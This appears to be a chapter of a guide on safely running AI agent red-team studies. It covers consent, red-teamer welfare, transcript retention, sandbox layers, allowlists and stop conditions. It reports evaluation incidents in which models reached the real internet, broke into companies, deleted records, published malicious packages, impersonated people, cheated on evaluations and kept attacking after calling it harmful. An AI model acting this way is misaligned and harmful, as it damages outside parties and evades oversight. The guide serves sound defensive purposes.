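Reviewers should ask what people might believe or do after an agent contacts them. Even an honest request for help takes up a volunteer software maintainer's time. The safest control is to give agents saved copies of web pages and block every form and message. If a study needs live pages, a person should approve each message before the agent sends it.

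The Common Rule defines interaction as communication or contact between investigator and subject, but doesn't specify whether a message from the investigator's AI agent counts. A team that plans to analyse how strangers reply to its agents should assume it does and go to the ethics board first.

### Hired red-teamers

Paid red-teamers may spend their days reading abuse, threats or descriptions of violence. Content moderators for online platforms face similar exposure, and researchers have documented its effects on their mental health. Red-teamers also have to produce such material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes how they role-play with a model and create distressing content with it, which carries its own risks.

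*AURA* (2024), a study of red-teamers, found in interviews that the better workers were at attacking a model, the worse they could feel about what they had made it produce. One interviewee found it reassuring to use a prepared list of prompts, because somebody else had thought of them. A bonus for each successful attack would reward people for the part of the job that can trouble them.

Evidence on lasting harm to red-teamers is limited. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on them and drew mainly on research on moderators, emergency workers and others who face repeated trauma. It warns of lasting symptoms, changed beliefs and substance abuse. Nobody yet knows how often red-teaming leads to these harms, but the precautions are easy enough to take without waiting for an answer.

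Anthropic tried several of these protections for workers in an early study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The researchers recommended that workers alternate with less harmful tasks, paid for time instead of setting quotas, and surveyed the people who reviewed the conversations, at first after every ten tasks (100 conversations). The reviewers generally enjoyed the work, but the people who wrote the attacks may have felt differently, and reviewers who disliked the task could have left before giving much feedback.

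Consent should be specific. Before participants agree, the team should describe the worst material they are likely to see, let them refuse particular subjects, and promise to pay them for time already worked if they stop early. It should also tell them whether it will publish their prompts and who will profit from them. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether red-teaming protects the public or merely uses it as a resource, which is a fair question for any company that invites volunteers to test its product.

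The invented study hires no attackers. Its two log readers will mostly see programming work, but a model can produce something unpleasant without being asked, so they should be free to hand over a log they don't want to finish.

### Deleting data and keeping evidence

Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. But investigators want the full transcript, because nobody knows beforehand which lines will matter. The US agencies' key practices call for logs that let investigators reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning, and for keeping rejected tool calls where an investigation needs them. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise organisations to reconcile such logging with their privacy duties before an incident.

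Repeating a run is a poor substitute for keeping its transcript. Participants at a NIST workshop said incidents can be hard to reproduce because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions (summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*).

Old transcripts have also revealed incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three break-ins, the earliest from April, according to Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. If the company had deleted transcripts after 60 days, it would have lost the April evidence. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company later searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached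 the open internet.

These cases support keeping transcripts for months, but not forever. A store that large is a privacy risk, and a small team can search its own records much sooner. A workable arrangement for the invented study has four parts.

The team keeps the full transcripts and network logs in a sealed evidence store and works from redacted copies. A separate results table, with one line per run and no transcript text, contains what later readers need to check the statistics. The redaction program must leave the fake password visible, because removing it would erase the evidence of a successful attack.

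Opening the evidence store requires both the security duty officer and the university's privacy officer, and the system records each opening. Team members can ask for a particular run but can't browse the store.

TechRadar compares the common 90-day limit on logs with three delays from 2026. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip, OpenAI told Australia about a breach after 84 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm one. The article advises companies that agents might attack, but a research team could also delete its records before an incident is detected, reported or confirmed. A fixed retention period of 180 days would outlast the longest of these delays by about two months. Counting from the last day of testing, 29 January 2027, the team would delete the transcripts on 28 July.

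If a team member or an outsider reports an incident, the privacy officer suspends deletion in writing. This hold first covers every run that used the same sandbox, because other agents may have found the same way out. The officer then lifts the hold on runs that investigators have cleared and reviews the rest every 90 days. A hold cannot begin without an incident, so nobody may keep data longer just because it might be useful one day.

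A hold can't preserve evidence of an incident that is discovered in August. To reduce that risk, a program should search all 660 runs for outside contacts in the week after testing and again before deletion, and a person should check every match. Some risk remains because the program can find only what the logs recorded.

### When real personal data turn up

Suppose a log reader sees what looks like a real customer's name, address and bank details. The procedure is short enough to pin beside the screen:

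1. **Stop the run.** If the data may have come from a shared file or an open network route, stop the other agents too.
2. **Do not copy anything.** Take no screenshots, paste nothing into an e-mail, and don't try a password or search for the person. Leave the transcript in the sealed store, since deleting it in a panic would destroy evidence.
3. **Record the minimum.** Note the time, the run number, the kind of data, the rough number of people, the apparent source and who has seen it. Leave out the data themselves.
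4. **Tell the privacy officer** within the hour, even if the data may turn out to be fake.
5. **Assess the duty to notify.** The privacy officer decides, with legal advice, whether a breach has occurred and who must report it.

An organisation has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify its data protection authority. Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* explains that it must generally do so unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the university becomes aware of a breach at 4 p.m. on Friday 22 January, the deadline is 4 p.m. on Monday, so a researcher who leaves the matter until after the weekend has used up most of the time.

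These limits may be relaxed. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents member states, backed a 96-hour deadline and a duty to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The team should therefore plan for 72 hours.

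Not every discovery of personal data is a breach at the university. If the model recited a telephone number from its training data, the university's security hasn't failed. If a team member left a colleague's real details in a planted file, the university has probably disclosed them to a provider without permission and may have to report it. If an agent got into an outside company's database, as one of Anthropic's models did, that company will usually have its own duty to report, so the university must tell it promptly.

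### The invented study's data table

| Data | Real people they may identify | Who can read them | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming job, hostile file and mock company's files | None; the team wrote them from scratch | Team and reviewers | None; the team publishes them when the embargo ends |
| Full transcripts and network logs | Team members, through login names; anyone a model happens to mention | Security duty officer and privacy officer, acting together | 28 July 2027, unless a hold applies |
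| Redacted transcripts | Anyone the redaction missed | Team members, including the two log readers | 28 July 2027, unless a hold applies |
| Messages at the collection address | Normally none, since only the fake password should arrive | The judging script, and the team when it checks a result | 28 July 2027, unless a hold applies |
| Results table | None | Everyone, after publication | None |
| Providers' stored copies | Anyone a model happens to mention | Each provider's authorised staff | The date in each provider's written terms |
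| Notes on personal data found by accident | The team member who found them | Privacy officer | One year after the case closes |

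## Configuring the sandbox

The sandbox is the main protection for people outside the study because it keeps the agents away from their systems. The packet's sandbox page lists everything an agent can reach and records how the team confirmed that it can reach nothing else.

The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance covers tests of agents' hacking ability and of agents meant for cyber defence. It concentrates on tests in which an agent can run code, use credentials or reach a network, or in which the testers have reduced the model's safeguards. The invented study falls just outside that description, but its agents also run code and use a network. The directorate recommends threat modelling, which means working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions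 or connections. It also warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Earlier in the year, several AI developers had unknowingly relied on a prompt to keep their models offline.

### Tests that were offline only in the instructions

The company Irregular builds simulated networks in which AI developers measure how well their models can hack. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July all involved Irregular's test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, in which three models entered the systems of three organisations.

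The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve secret information. Anthropic set no limit on where the models could look. It had told the models that they were offline, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet, and neither company noticed.

| Model | Runs | What it reached | How it treated signs that the target was real |
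|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Login details and several hundred rows of live data at a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that installed a malicious software package it had published, then further systems at a security company that owned one of them | Noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided that the internet was simulated |
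| An internal research model | 1 | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked.

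Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed everything they encountered was simulated. By September it thought it had put too much weight on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of the original run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had said so about 1% of the time during the run itself.

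The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45% of replays, much as before. Reminding the model which systems were in scope worked better, but only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

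These replays began partway through an attack, so they don't show how well a rule would work if the model read it at the start. But the research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic replayed that moment.

Other developers had used the same environment. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models, which had also been told it was offline, had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. The next day, Meta told Reuters that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, according to Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*. Willison (2026) noted that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during another test run by Irregular. Google said the model had stopped in all three cases.

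OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was different because the models broke out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against treating all these cases as one repeated failure. It describes another cause at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, where the testers' allowlist permitted too much.

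A competent check before the first run would have found Irregular's open connection and might have found Moonshot's loose allowlist. It would probably have missed a flaw nobody knew about. A team therefore needs several layers of containment and people monitoring the study who can halt it.

Telling a model that it is offline does not isolate it, and in these tests it may have made matters worse. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. A clear scope is useful, but an agent can misread it or lose track of it after a few turns.

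### Irregular's postmortem and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a postmortem published on 14 August 2026, deals mainly with a fictional name that matched a real website's. The company says its engineers normally check fictional names against real companies and websites, but they missed this little-known site. The models' instructions gave both the fictional name and the target's internal addresses, and in most runs the models stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, they targeted the real site, usually hundreds of turns into the run. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

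An event that happens once in 10,000 runs is very hard to discover through trial runs, since a team would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. But anyone could have found the open connection behind these events in seconds by trying to load a web page from inside the sandbox.

Security specialists found the postmortem evasive, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that it gave no total number of incidents. Irregular argued that its customers had all disclosed the same underlying issue, not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. A month later, Google confirmed that three more companies had been affected, which supports him.

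Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the obscurity of the domain, and the possibility that someone may register a matching domain after a test has been designed. These call for different remedies. Irregular's plan to recheck names continually would help with later registrations, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the first search.

On 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more direct about the internet connection, saying that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The company has promised a white paper on safer evaluations. In its postmortem, it has already concluded that it and its customers should document each test's setup and assumptions together. In an approval packet,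 the configuration sheet records this information.

### The layers of a sandbox

In their key practices, the US agencies recommend using single-use infrastructure where possible and giving agents only the access their task requires. They also recommend a strict egress allowlist, which lets a sandbox contact only the outside addresses on the list. Permitted traffic should pass through a monitored gateway, The Vanguard USA reports.

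TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a scale, published in March 2026 and still under review, that rates each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4 by how firmly it is enforced. A control scores 0 if nothing enforces it and 1 if the agent's software can ignore it, so an instruction to stay offline would score 1 at best. It scores 2 if software enforces it and the agent can't bypass it, but an operator could change it. It scores 3 if the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if it is built into the system's structure. The article's author runs Coder, a company in this market, but the scale is useful for reading a configuration sheet.

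**Disposable machines.** If two runs use the same machine, the second agent may find files, logins or altered settings left by the first. This is a security problem, and it also invalidates statistics that treat the runs as independent. The usual remedy is to create a new machine for each run from one saved image and destroy it afterwards. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a virtual machine or something similar, so that the sandbox doesn't share the host's kernel. To check that nothing carries over between runs, a tester leaves a marker file on one machine, destroys the machine, starts another and looks for the file.

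A sandbox can also fail to start without anyone noticing. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, explains that if its sandbox can't start, an agent's job may still run without it, leaving only a warning in the log. Customers can now choose a setting that makes the job fail instead. Any harness should likewise fail if its sandbox isn't working. The team can test this by removing the sandbox's rules, with no agent present, and confirming that the harness doesn't start.

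The **network egress** layer protects outsiders most directly. The allowlist belongs on a gateway outside the agent's machine, since an agent with full control of its machine could change rules stored there. Each entry should be as narrow as possible. GitLab points out that every permitted service extends an agent's reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections.

Many model providers offer web search or run code on their own computers. If an agent could switch these features on, it would have a route to the internet through an approved address. The gateway should therefore pass on only the kind of request the study needs, and only to the model version under test. This would also prevent an agent from starting extra, unrecorded copies of a model, a channel that the US agencies single out.

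**Name lookup.** A computer finds a website by using a name server to turn the site's name into a numeric address. If the sandbox uses an ordinary name server, a fictional company's name may lead to a real company's site, and the lookup sends information outside the sandbox. A local name server can instead use a short list of names and forward no requests. To check this, the tester looks up a listed name, which should return an address inside the sandbox, and a well-known public website, which should return no address.

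The bodies that manage internet names have reserved several endings, including .test, .example and .invalid, that nobody can register. A mock company whose addresses all end in .test can't share a web address with a real business, even if the team's search was careless or someone registers a similar name later. This avoids all three problems that Woodward identified. However, a model may recognise the ending and infer that it is in a test. A team that can't accept this risk could register an ordinary-looking name itself and keep control of it for as long as the test materials exist.

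**Software packages.** An agent with access to a public registry may download a malicious package or, as Mythos 5 did, publish one. The invented team plans to use local copies, which remove the need for a registry. The team should record the copies' exact versions and hashes and make them read-only. Before the first run, a tester should check that a listed package installs, that an unlisted one does not, and that they can find no way to upload anything.

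**Credentials.** NVIDIA recommends supplying secrets without exposing them to the agent. For example, the gateway can hold the key to the model provider's service and add it to each request after it leaves the sandbox. The Australian Signals Directorate advises limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. The tester searches the new machine for anything that looks like a key and asks the cloud host's login service for one, which it should refuse. The tester then cancels a temporary key and confirms that it no longer works.

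**Shared storage.** Sandboxes that share a folder are not fully separate, because an agent in one can leave files for an agent in another. Even a shared package cache (a store of downloaded software) can have this effect. Willison quotes a warning from the cryptographer Matthew Green about independently sandboxed training runs that share such a cache. Green argues that if personal agents shared e-mail and documents in a similar way, they would have what a worm needs to spread. The harness can avoid shared storage by copying the task into each machine at the start and copying the results out at the end. To check that sandboxes are separate, a tester can write a file in one and try to find it from another.

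**Logs.** An agent may be able to alter a log kept on its own machine. The harness and gateway should therefore keep their own records of commands and connections and send them to a separate account, where new entries can be added but nobody in the sandbox can edit or delete old ones. To test the logging, a tester performs a known list of actions, compares the list with the log, then tries to remove an entry from inside the sandbox. The log must include blocked attempts as well as successful ones, since a blocked attempt may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way out.

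The US agencies suggest adding canaries, which are decoys such as a fake key placed where no agent should go. Somebody has to watch for the alarms they raise, so canaries depend on the arrangements for monitoring and shutdown.

### Realism and containment

The main argument for giving agents internet access is that real attackers have it and use it to look up documentation, download tools and research their targets. An agent that fails on a closed network might succeed on the open internet, and a developer who relied on the closed test would then underestimate the danger. Irregular therefore considers controlled internet access "at times critical" to a realistic evaluation.

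In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents live internet access so that they could find their own tools, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports that AISI found 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. The most serious sequence included an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, using false identities to pressure one of its maintainers. AISI found no evidence of subsequent harm.

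OpenAI reports that two of the 19 actions involved its GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. The institute's prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems out of scope, which Anthropic's prompts for Irregular's tests had not done. However, the institute hadn't told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and it thinks this may have contributed to the unauthorised actions.

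Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October, after the summer's disclosures, in which agents in another company's evaluation probed the research institute's site and impersonated staff. The agents obtained no private data.

Models may recognise that a closed test is simulated, which makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

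A middle course is to copy outside services into the sandbox. Diario TI reports that Ava Callegari, writing for WebProNews, proposed increasing realism in stages. Testers would start with simulated networks, copied services and synthetic targets, then move to monitored environments with decoy data and authorised destinations. They would use outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list and human approval.

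Local copies would meet many of the needs testers cite for internet access. A team can store common hacking tools, a package registry, documentation and saved web pages. If an agent requests something missing, the team can find the request in the log and decide whether to add the item for later runs. The agent will still have fewer options than a real attacker, so a failed attack in such a test is weaker evidence of safety than a successful one is of danger.

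Good copies also make isolation more important. Anthropic's research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a full replica. As simulations become more convincing, that conclusion will become more reasonable, and teams will be less able to rely on a model to recognise the real internet.

Live access is easiest to justify when the result could change a decision about releasing a model, copies of the outside systems have proved inadequate, and the owners of those systems have agreed. Even then, the gateway can restrict the agent to those systems. Wanting realism in general isn't enough, because strangers would bear the risk. The invented study doesn't need live access, because it tests whether an agent obeys a hostile file, and the file, the job and the destination for the password can all be inside the study's boundary.

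### The invented study's sheet

The sheet below combines each setting with the check that the team must complete before the first run.

| Layer | Setting | Pre-run check and required result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | A new virtual machine for each run, from one saved image; no more than 20 at once | A marker file does not survive into the next machine; the image's hash matches the approved one |
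| Network | Every route blocked except the gateway, which allows only that run's model provider and the collection server | A connection to the team's outside test server fails by name and by numeric address |
| Provider's service | The registered model version only, with web search and remote code tools off | A request to the registered model succeeds; requests for another model or for web search fail |
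| Name lookup | A local list, with no outside lookups; all names in the mock company's files and the hostile file end in .test | Listed names lead to the right machines; a public website's name gets no answer; a search of the files finds no other web addresses |
| Packages | Read-only copies of listed versions in each sandbox | A listed package installs; an unlisted one does not; an upload fails |
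| Credentials | One temporary provider key per run, held by the gateway, with a spending cap; cloud login service blocked | A search finds no key except the fake password; the login service refuses a request; a cancelled key stops working |
| Shared storage | No shared folders; the collection server stores what arrives and sends nothing back | A file written in one sandbox is invisible in another; a test message reaches the collection server, and no sandbox can read it |
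| Logs | The harness and gateway write to a separate account that agents can't enter | Every attempt above appears in the log, and an attempt to delete an entry fails |
| Instructions | No statement that the agent is offline or in a simulation | A reviewer reads the exact text the agents will receive |

Each run's allowlist is narrower than the scope statement, which names all three providers, because an agent built on one company's model does not need to contact the other two. The collection server needs careful configuration because all 20 agents can reach it. If it returned what other agents had sent, it would act as shared storage.

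The destination in the hostile file also has a reserved name, which resolves to the collection server only on the study's local name server. If someone copied the file and used it unchanged outside the study, an agent that obeyed it would have nowhere to send the data.

A connection can fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox, so testing that the sandbox blocks a connection takes some preparation. The team sets up a small web server that it controls, outside the study, and leaves it off the allowlist. The tester opens the server's page from an ordinary computer, tries to reach it from inside a sandbox, then opens it from the ordinary computer again. If both outside attempts succeed and the inside one fails, the sandbox probably blocked the connection.

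The tester has to try the numeric address as well as the name, because a sandbox that blocked name lookups but left the network open would pass a test that used only the name. If the machines support IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, the tester has to try both, since a firewall may block one and allow the other. A name ending in .invalid is a poor target because it fails on every network, even an open one.

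On Friday 8 January, a member of the security office who didn't build the sandbox goes through the whole sheet with no agent running. She then spends the afternoon trying to get out of the sandbox, using the same permissions an agent would have. The US agencies recommend that operators attack their own controls in this way, with both people and AI systems, before relying on them. They recommend using AI systems only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. A small team should have a person test first, because an agent that found a way out might use it.

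Settings can change after they have been tested, so the harness repeats the connection test by script on every new machine. It starts the agent only if the connection fails and the log records the attempt. This adds a few seconds to each of the 660 runs. A person repeats the full sheet after any change to the image, the gateway or the allowlist.

If any result is wrong, no agent starts until the team has corrected the fault and the security office has rechecked the sandbox. The team also has to be able to trace faults discovered later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator who finds a configuration error after three months could tell a client which runs it affected. For the invented study, the harness writes the image's hash, the allowlist's version and the connection test result at the top of each run's log.

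## Stop conditions and restarting a halted study

A sandbox that passes every check can still fail later, because someone changes a setting or an agent finds a flaw that the checks missed. The packet therefore needs stop conditions, which are events or thresholds, fixed in advance, that halt a run or the whole study. These safety conditions are separate from the statistical rule for ending data collection, which a team can automate with a tool such as optstop, from the UK's AISI.

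### What a usable stop condition contains

A usable stop condition has a signal, a threshold, an action, a maximum delay and a person responsible. In the invented study, for example, if the gateway's log shows an agent trying to contact an address that isn't on the allowlist (the signal), even once (the threshold), the harness pauses that run (the action) within five seconds (the maximum delay). The security duty officer (the person responsible) then decides whether the run may continue.

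The stop condition "the team will stop the study if harm occurs" is too vague because it doesn't specify who must act or what to look for. Harm may also appear late, or where the team can't see it. AISI found no evidence of harm from its agents' 19 unauthorised actions in July 2026, so a team that waited for harm would have let the agents continue.

"If an agent behaves unexpectedly" is also a poor stop condition, because red-teamers are looking for surprising behaviour, and two people watching the same agent could halt it at quite different points. "If costs become excessive" is easy to fix by specifying an amount.

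The threshold for stopping has to allow for whatever the study provokes on purpose. In the invented study, sending the fake password anywhere except the team's collection address triggers a stop.

A decoy credential needs similar care. The team could put one worthless login key on the gateway and another in the account that holds the logs. An agent can't find either key without first getting out of its sandbox, so a single attempt to use one is strong evidence of an escape. The fake password can't serve as a decoy, because the hostile file contains instructions for agents to take it.

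### Halting one run, all similar runs or the study

Halting one run is enough when the cause is confined to that run, such as when an agent gets stuck and uses up its budget. If other runs could share the cause, they should stop too. In the invented study, any fault in the image or the gateway should stop every run, because all 20 sandboxes share both. The US agencies recommend shutting down the affected agent automatically and pausing similar ones, according to the National Law Review.

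Agents can also leave resources for each other. During the July tests, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. If AISI had halted only the first agent, the others could have continued its work.

Ending the study is a different decision because it withdraws the approval. It is right when an event falls outside what the approver agreed to. For instance, the head of information security approved the invented study on the understanding that agents couldn't reach strangers' systems. If an agent does reach one, the team has to submit a new packet before continuing, even if it has repaired the gateway.

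Any team member should be able to pause the study without asking permission, so that a junior researcher who sees something odd doesn't have to persuade anyone first. Only a named person should be able to resume the study.

### Actions taken during the delay

The agents carry on working while people find out what is happening. Before a halt takes effect, they take

$$\text{agents} \times \text{actions per minute} \times \text{minutes to detect, decide and terminate}$$

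actions. Suppose each agent in the invented study runs a command or uses another tool every ten seconds, which is 6 actions a minute. An alarm takes 10 minutes to reach somebody, she spends 5 minutes deciding what to do, and the shutdown takes 1 minute. In that time the agents take

$$20 \times 6 \times 16 = 1{,}920 \text{ actions}.$$

If software detects the event and pauses every run within 5 seconds, they take

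$$20 \times 6 \times \tfrac{5}{60} = 10 \text{ actions}.$$

Most of the 1,920 actions would probably be harmless, since only an agent that had escaped could touch someone else's system. One escaped agent would account for 96 of them, which may be enough to enter a server and damage what is on it. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, MeriTalk reports.

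By the same calculation, detection is the delay to reduce first. Cutting detection time from 10 minutes to 5 seconds would leave 730 actions, whereas cutting shutdown time from 1 minute to 1 second would still leave about 1,800.

Even 5 seconds is too long for an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an e-mail to a stranger, so that kind of action needs to be blocked beforehand. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

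A limit on the length of each run helps when every alarm fails. The agents that attacked a real website from Irregular's simulations usually did so only after hundreds of turns. A 60-minute limit would allow each agent in the invented study at most about 360 actions. Such limits can distort tests of hacking ability, because AISI has found that agents' measured capability changes when they are allowed more computing resources. This matters little in the invented study because its programming job is short.

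### The UK institute's incident of July 2026

Most of the delay can come before anyone knows there is a problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By design, the agents had internet access and no developer filters against hacking. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

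Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took the 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The timeline of this run in AISI's technical report, which Willison shows, extends to 34.5 hours.

The evaluation had no live monitoring. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and treated it as a security incident. They halted every related evaluation and shut off internal use of the strongest models. Within an hour of the alert, they had terminated every run and isolated the relevant machines.

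An hour is quick for a response that depends on people, but it is only about 3% of 34.5 hours. At the invented study's rate of 6 actions a minute, one agent would take 360 actions in the hour and 12,420 in the whole period, so even an instant shutdown after the alert would have reduced the total only slightly.

The detection was also partly luck. The agent set off the alert because it used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If an ordinary connection had been enough, AISI's general monitoring might have missed it for longer. One outsider publicly warned that the code was malicious while the agent was still at work, and the agent disputed the warning. The outsider had no obvious way of knowing that a British government body was running the agent, because it was using false identities.

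AISI partly attributes the unauthorised actions to an error in the task instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had also judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised actions, it published its finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters.

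AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes:

- **Internet access.** AISI would build finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.
- **Monitoring.** Software would watch each evaluation as it ran, and would be able to flag or block actions outside the scope.
- **Evaluation design.** Staff would assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, limit in advance how far it could go, and check that each task was solvable by the intended route.

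On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation activity. It described this as the end of a first phase, with more work to come.

These conditions are a good model for other teams because AISI published them before it met them, so outsiders could compare what it had promised with what it did. The weakness is that AISI itself announced that it had met them. In August it also said it intended to work with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on an independent review of the incident, but they had not yet agreed what the review would cover.

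### Why a warning to the agent is not a halt

On 23 October AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions and let it continue, or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the rate of attacks didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The model would answer that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. It mistook real people for simulated ones, which let it continue, and never made the opposite mistake.

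Anthropic published a separate analysis the same day, for which it replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). However, AISI noted that other models had also made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulated tests.

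Like Anthropic's earlier replays, these began partway through a run, so the 83% doesn't predict how often a fresh run would go wrong. The results are still useful for choosing a stop action. The halt has to come from people or software outside the model and work without the model's cooperation. Telling a straying agent that its target is real, or asking it whether its plan is safe, isn't a reliable way to stop it, because Mythos 5 could correctly answer whether its plan was safe and attack anyway.

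Models also differ in how persistent they are, so a team that tests its stop system on a cautious model learns little about how well the system would work on a persistent one.

Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true, but those systems weren't monitoring AISI's runs, so the incident didn't test the claim.

### False alarms, and triggers that act without a person

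A trigger should act automatically when its signal is clear and any delay could hurt someone outside the study. The main argument against automatic halts is that false alarms waste runs. In the invented study, destroying all 20 machines after a false alarm could lose the team 20 of its 600 registered runs, and the registration has no provision for replacing them.

The team can avoid most of this loss by pausing machines instead of destroying them. The harness disconnects a virtual machine from the network and freezes it with its memory and files intact. If the alarm was false, the run resumes from the same step.

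Signals that need interpretation cause more trouble. Suppose a monitoring program reads every action for signs of deception and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. If the 660 runs average 100 actions each, the program will raise

$$660 \times 100 \times \tfrac{1}{1{,}000} = 66$$

false alarms, or six on each of the 11 testing days. If one agent really did try to deceive somebody, only one alarm in 67 would be genuine, and an officer who has dismissed dozens of false ones may well dismiss that one too. The team could make the program less sensitive, but it would then miss more. A better arrangement is for such an alarm to pause only the run concerned, and for the officer to see the exact action that caused it.

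Language models are often used as monitors of this kind, and the US agencies advise operators to treat an agent's output as if it might contain exploits aimed at the monitor. This risk is almost certain to matter in the invented study, because a language model that read the logs would also read the hostile file. The team therefore uses fixed rules for its most important triggers. If it adds a language model, that model can raise an alarm but can't cancel one or send anything out.

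Fixed rules need some preparation too. Operating systems routinely contact outside servers to look for updates or check the time, so the team turns those features off in the saved image. The harness's connection test deliberately tries an unlisted address, so the rule about unlisted addresses takes effect after that test and before the agent starts.

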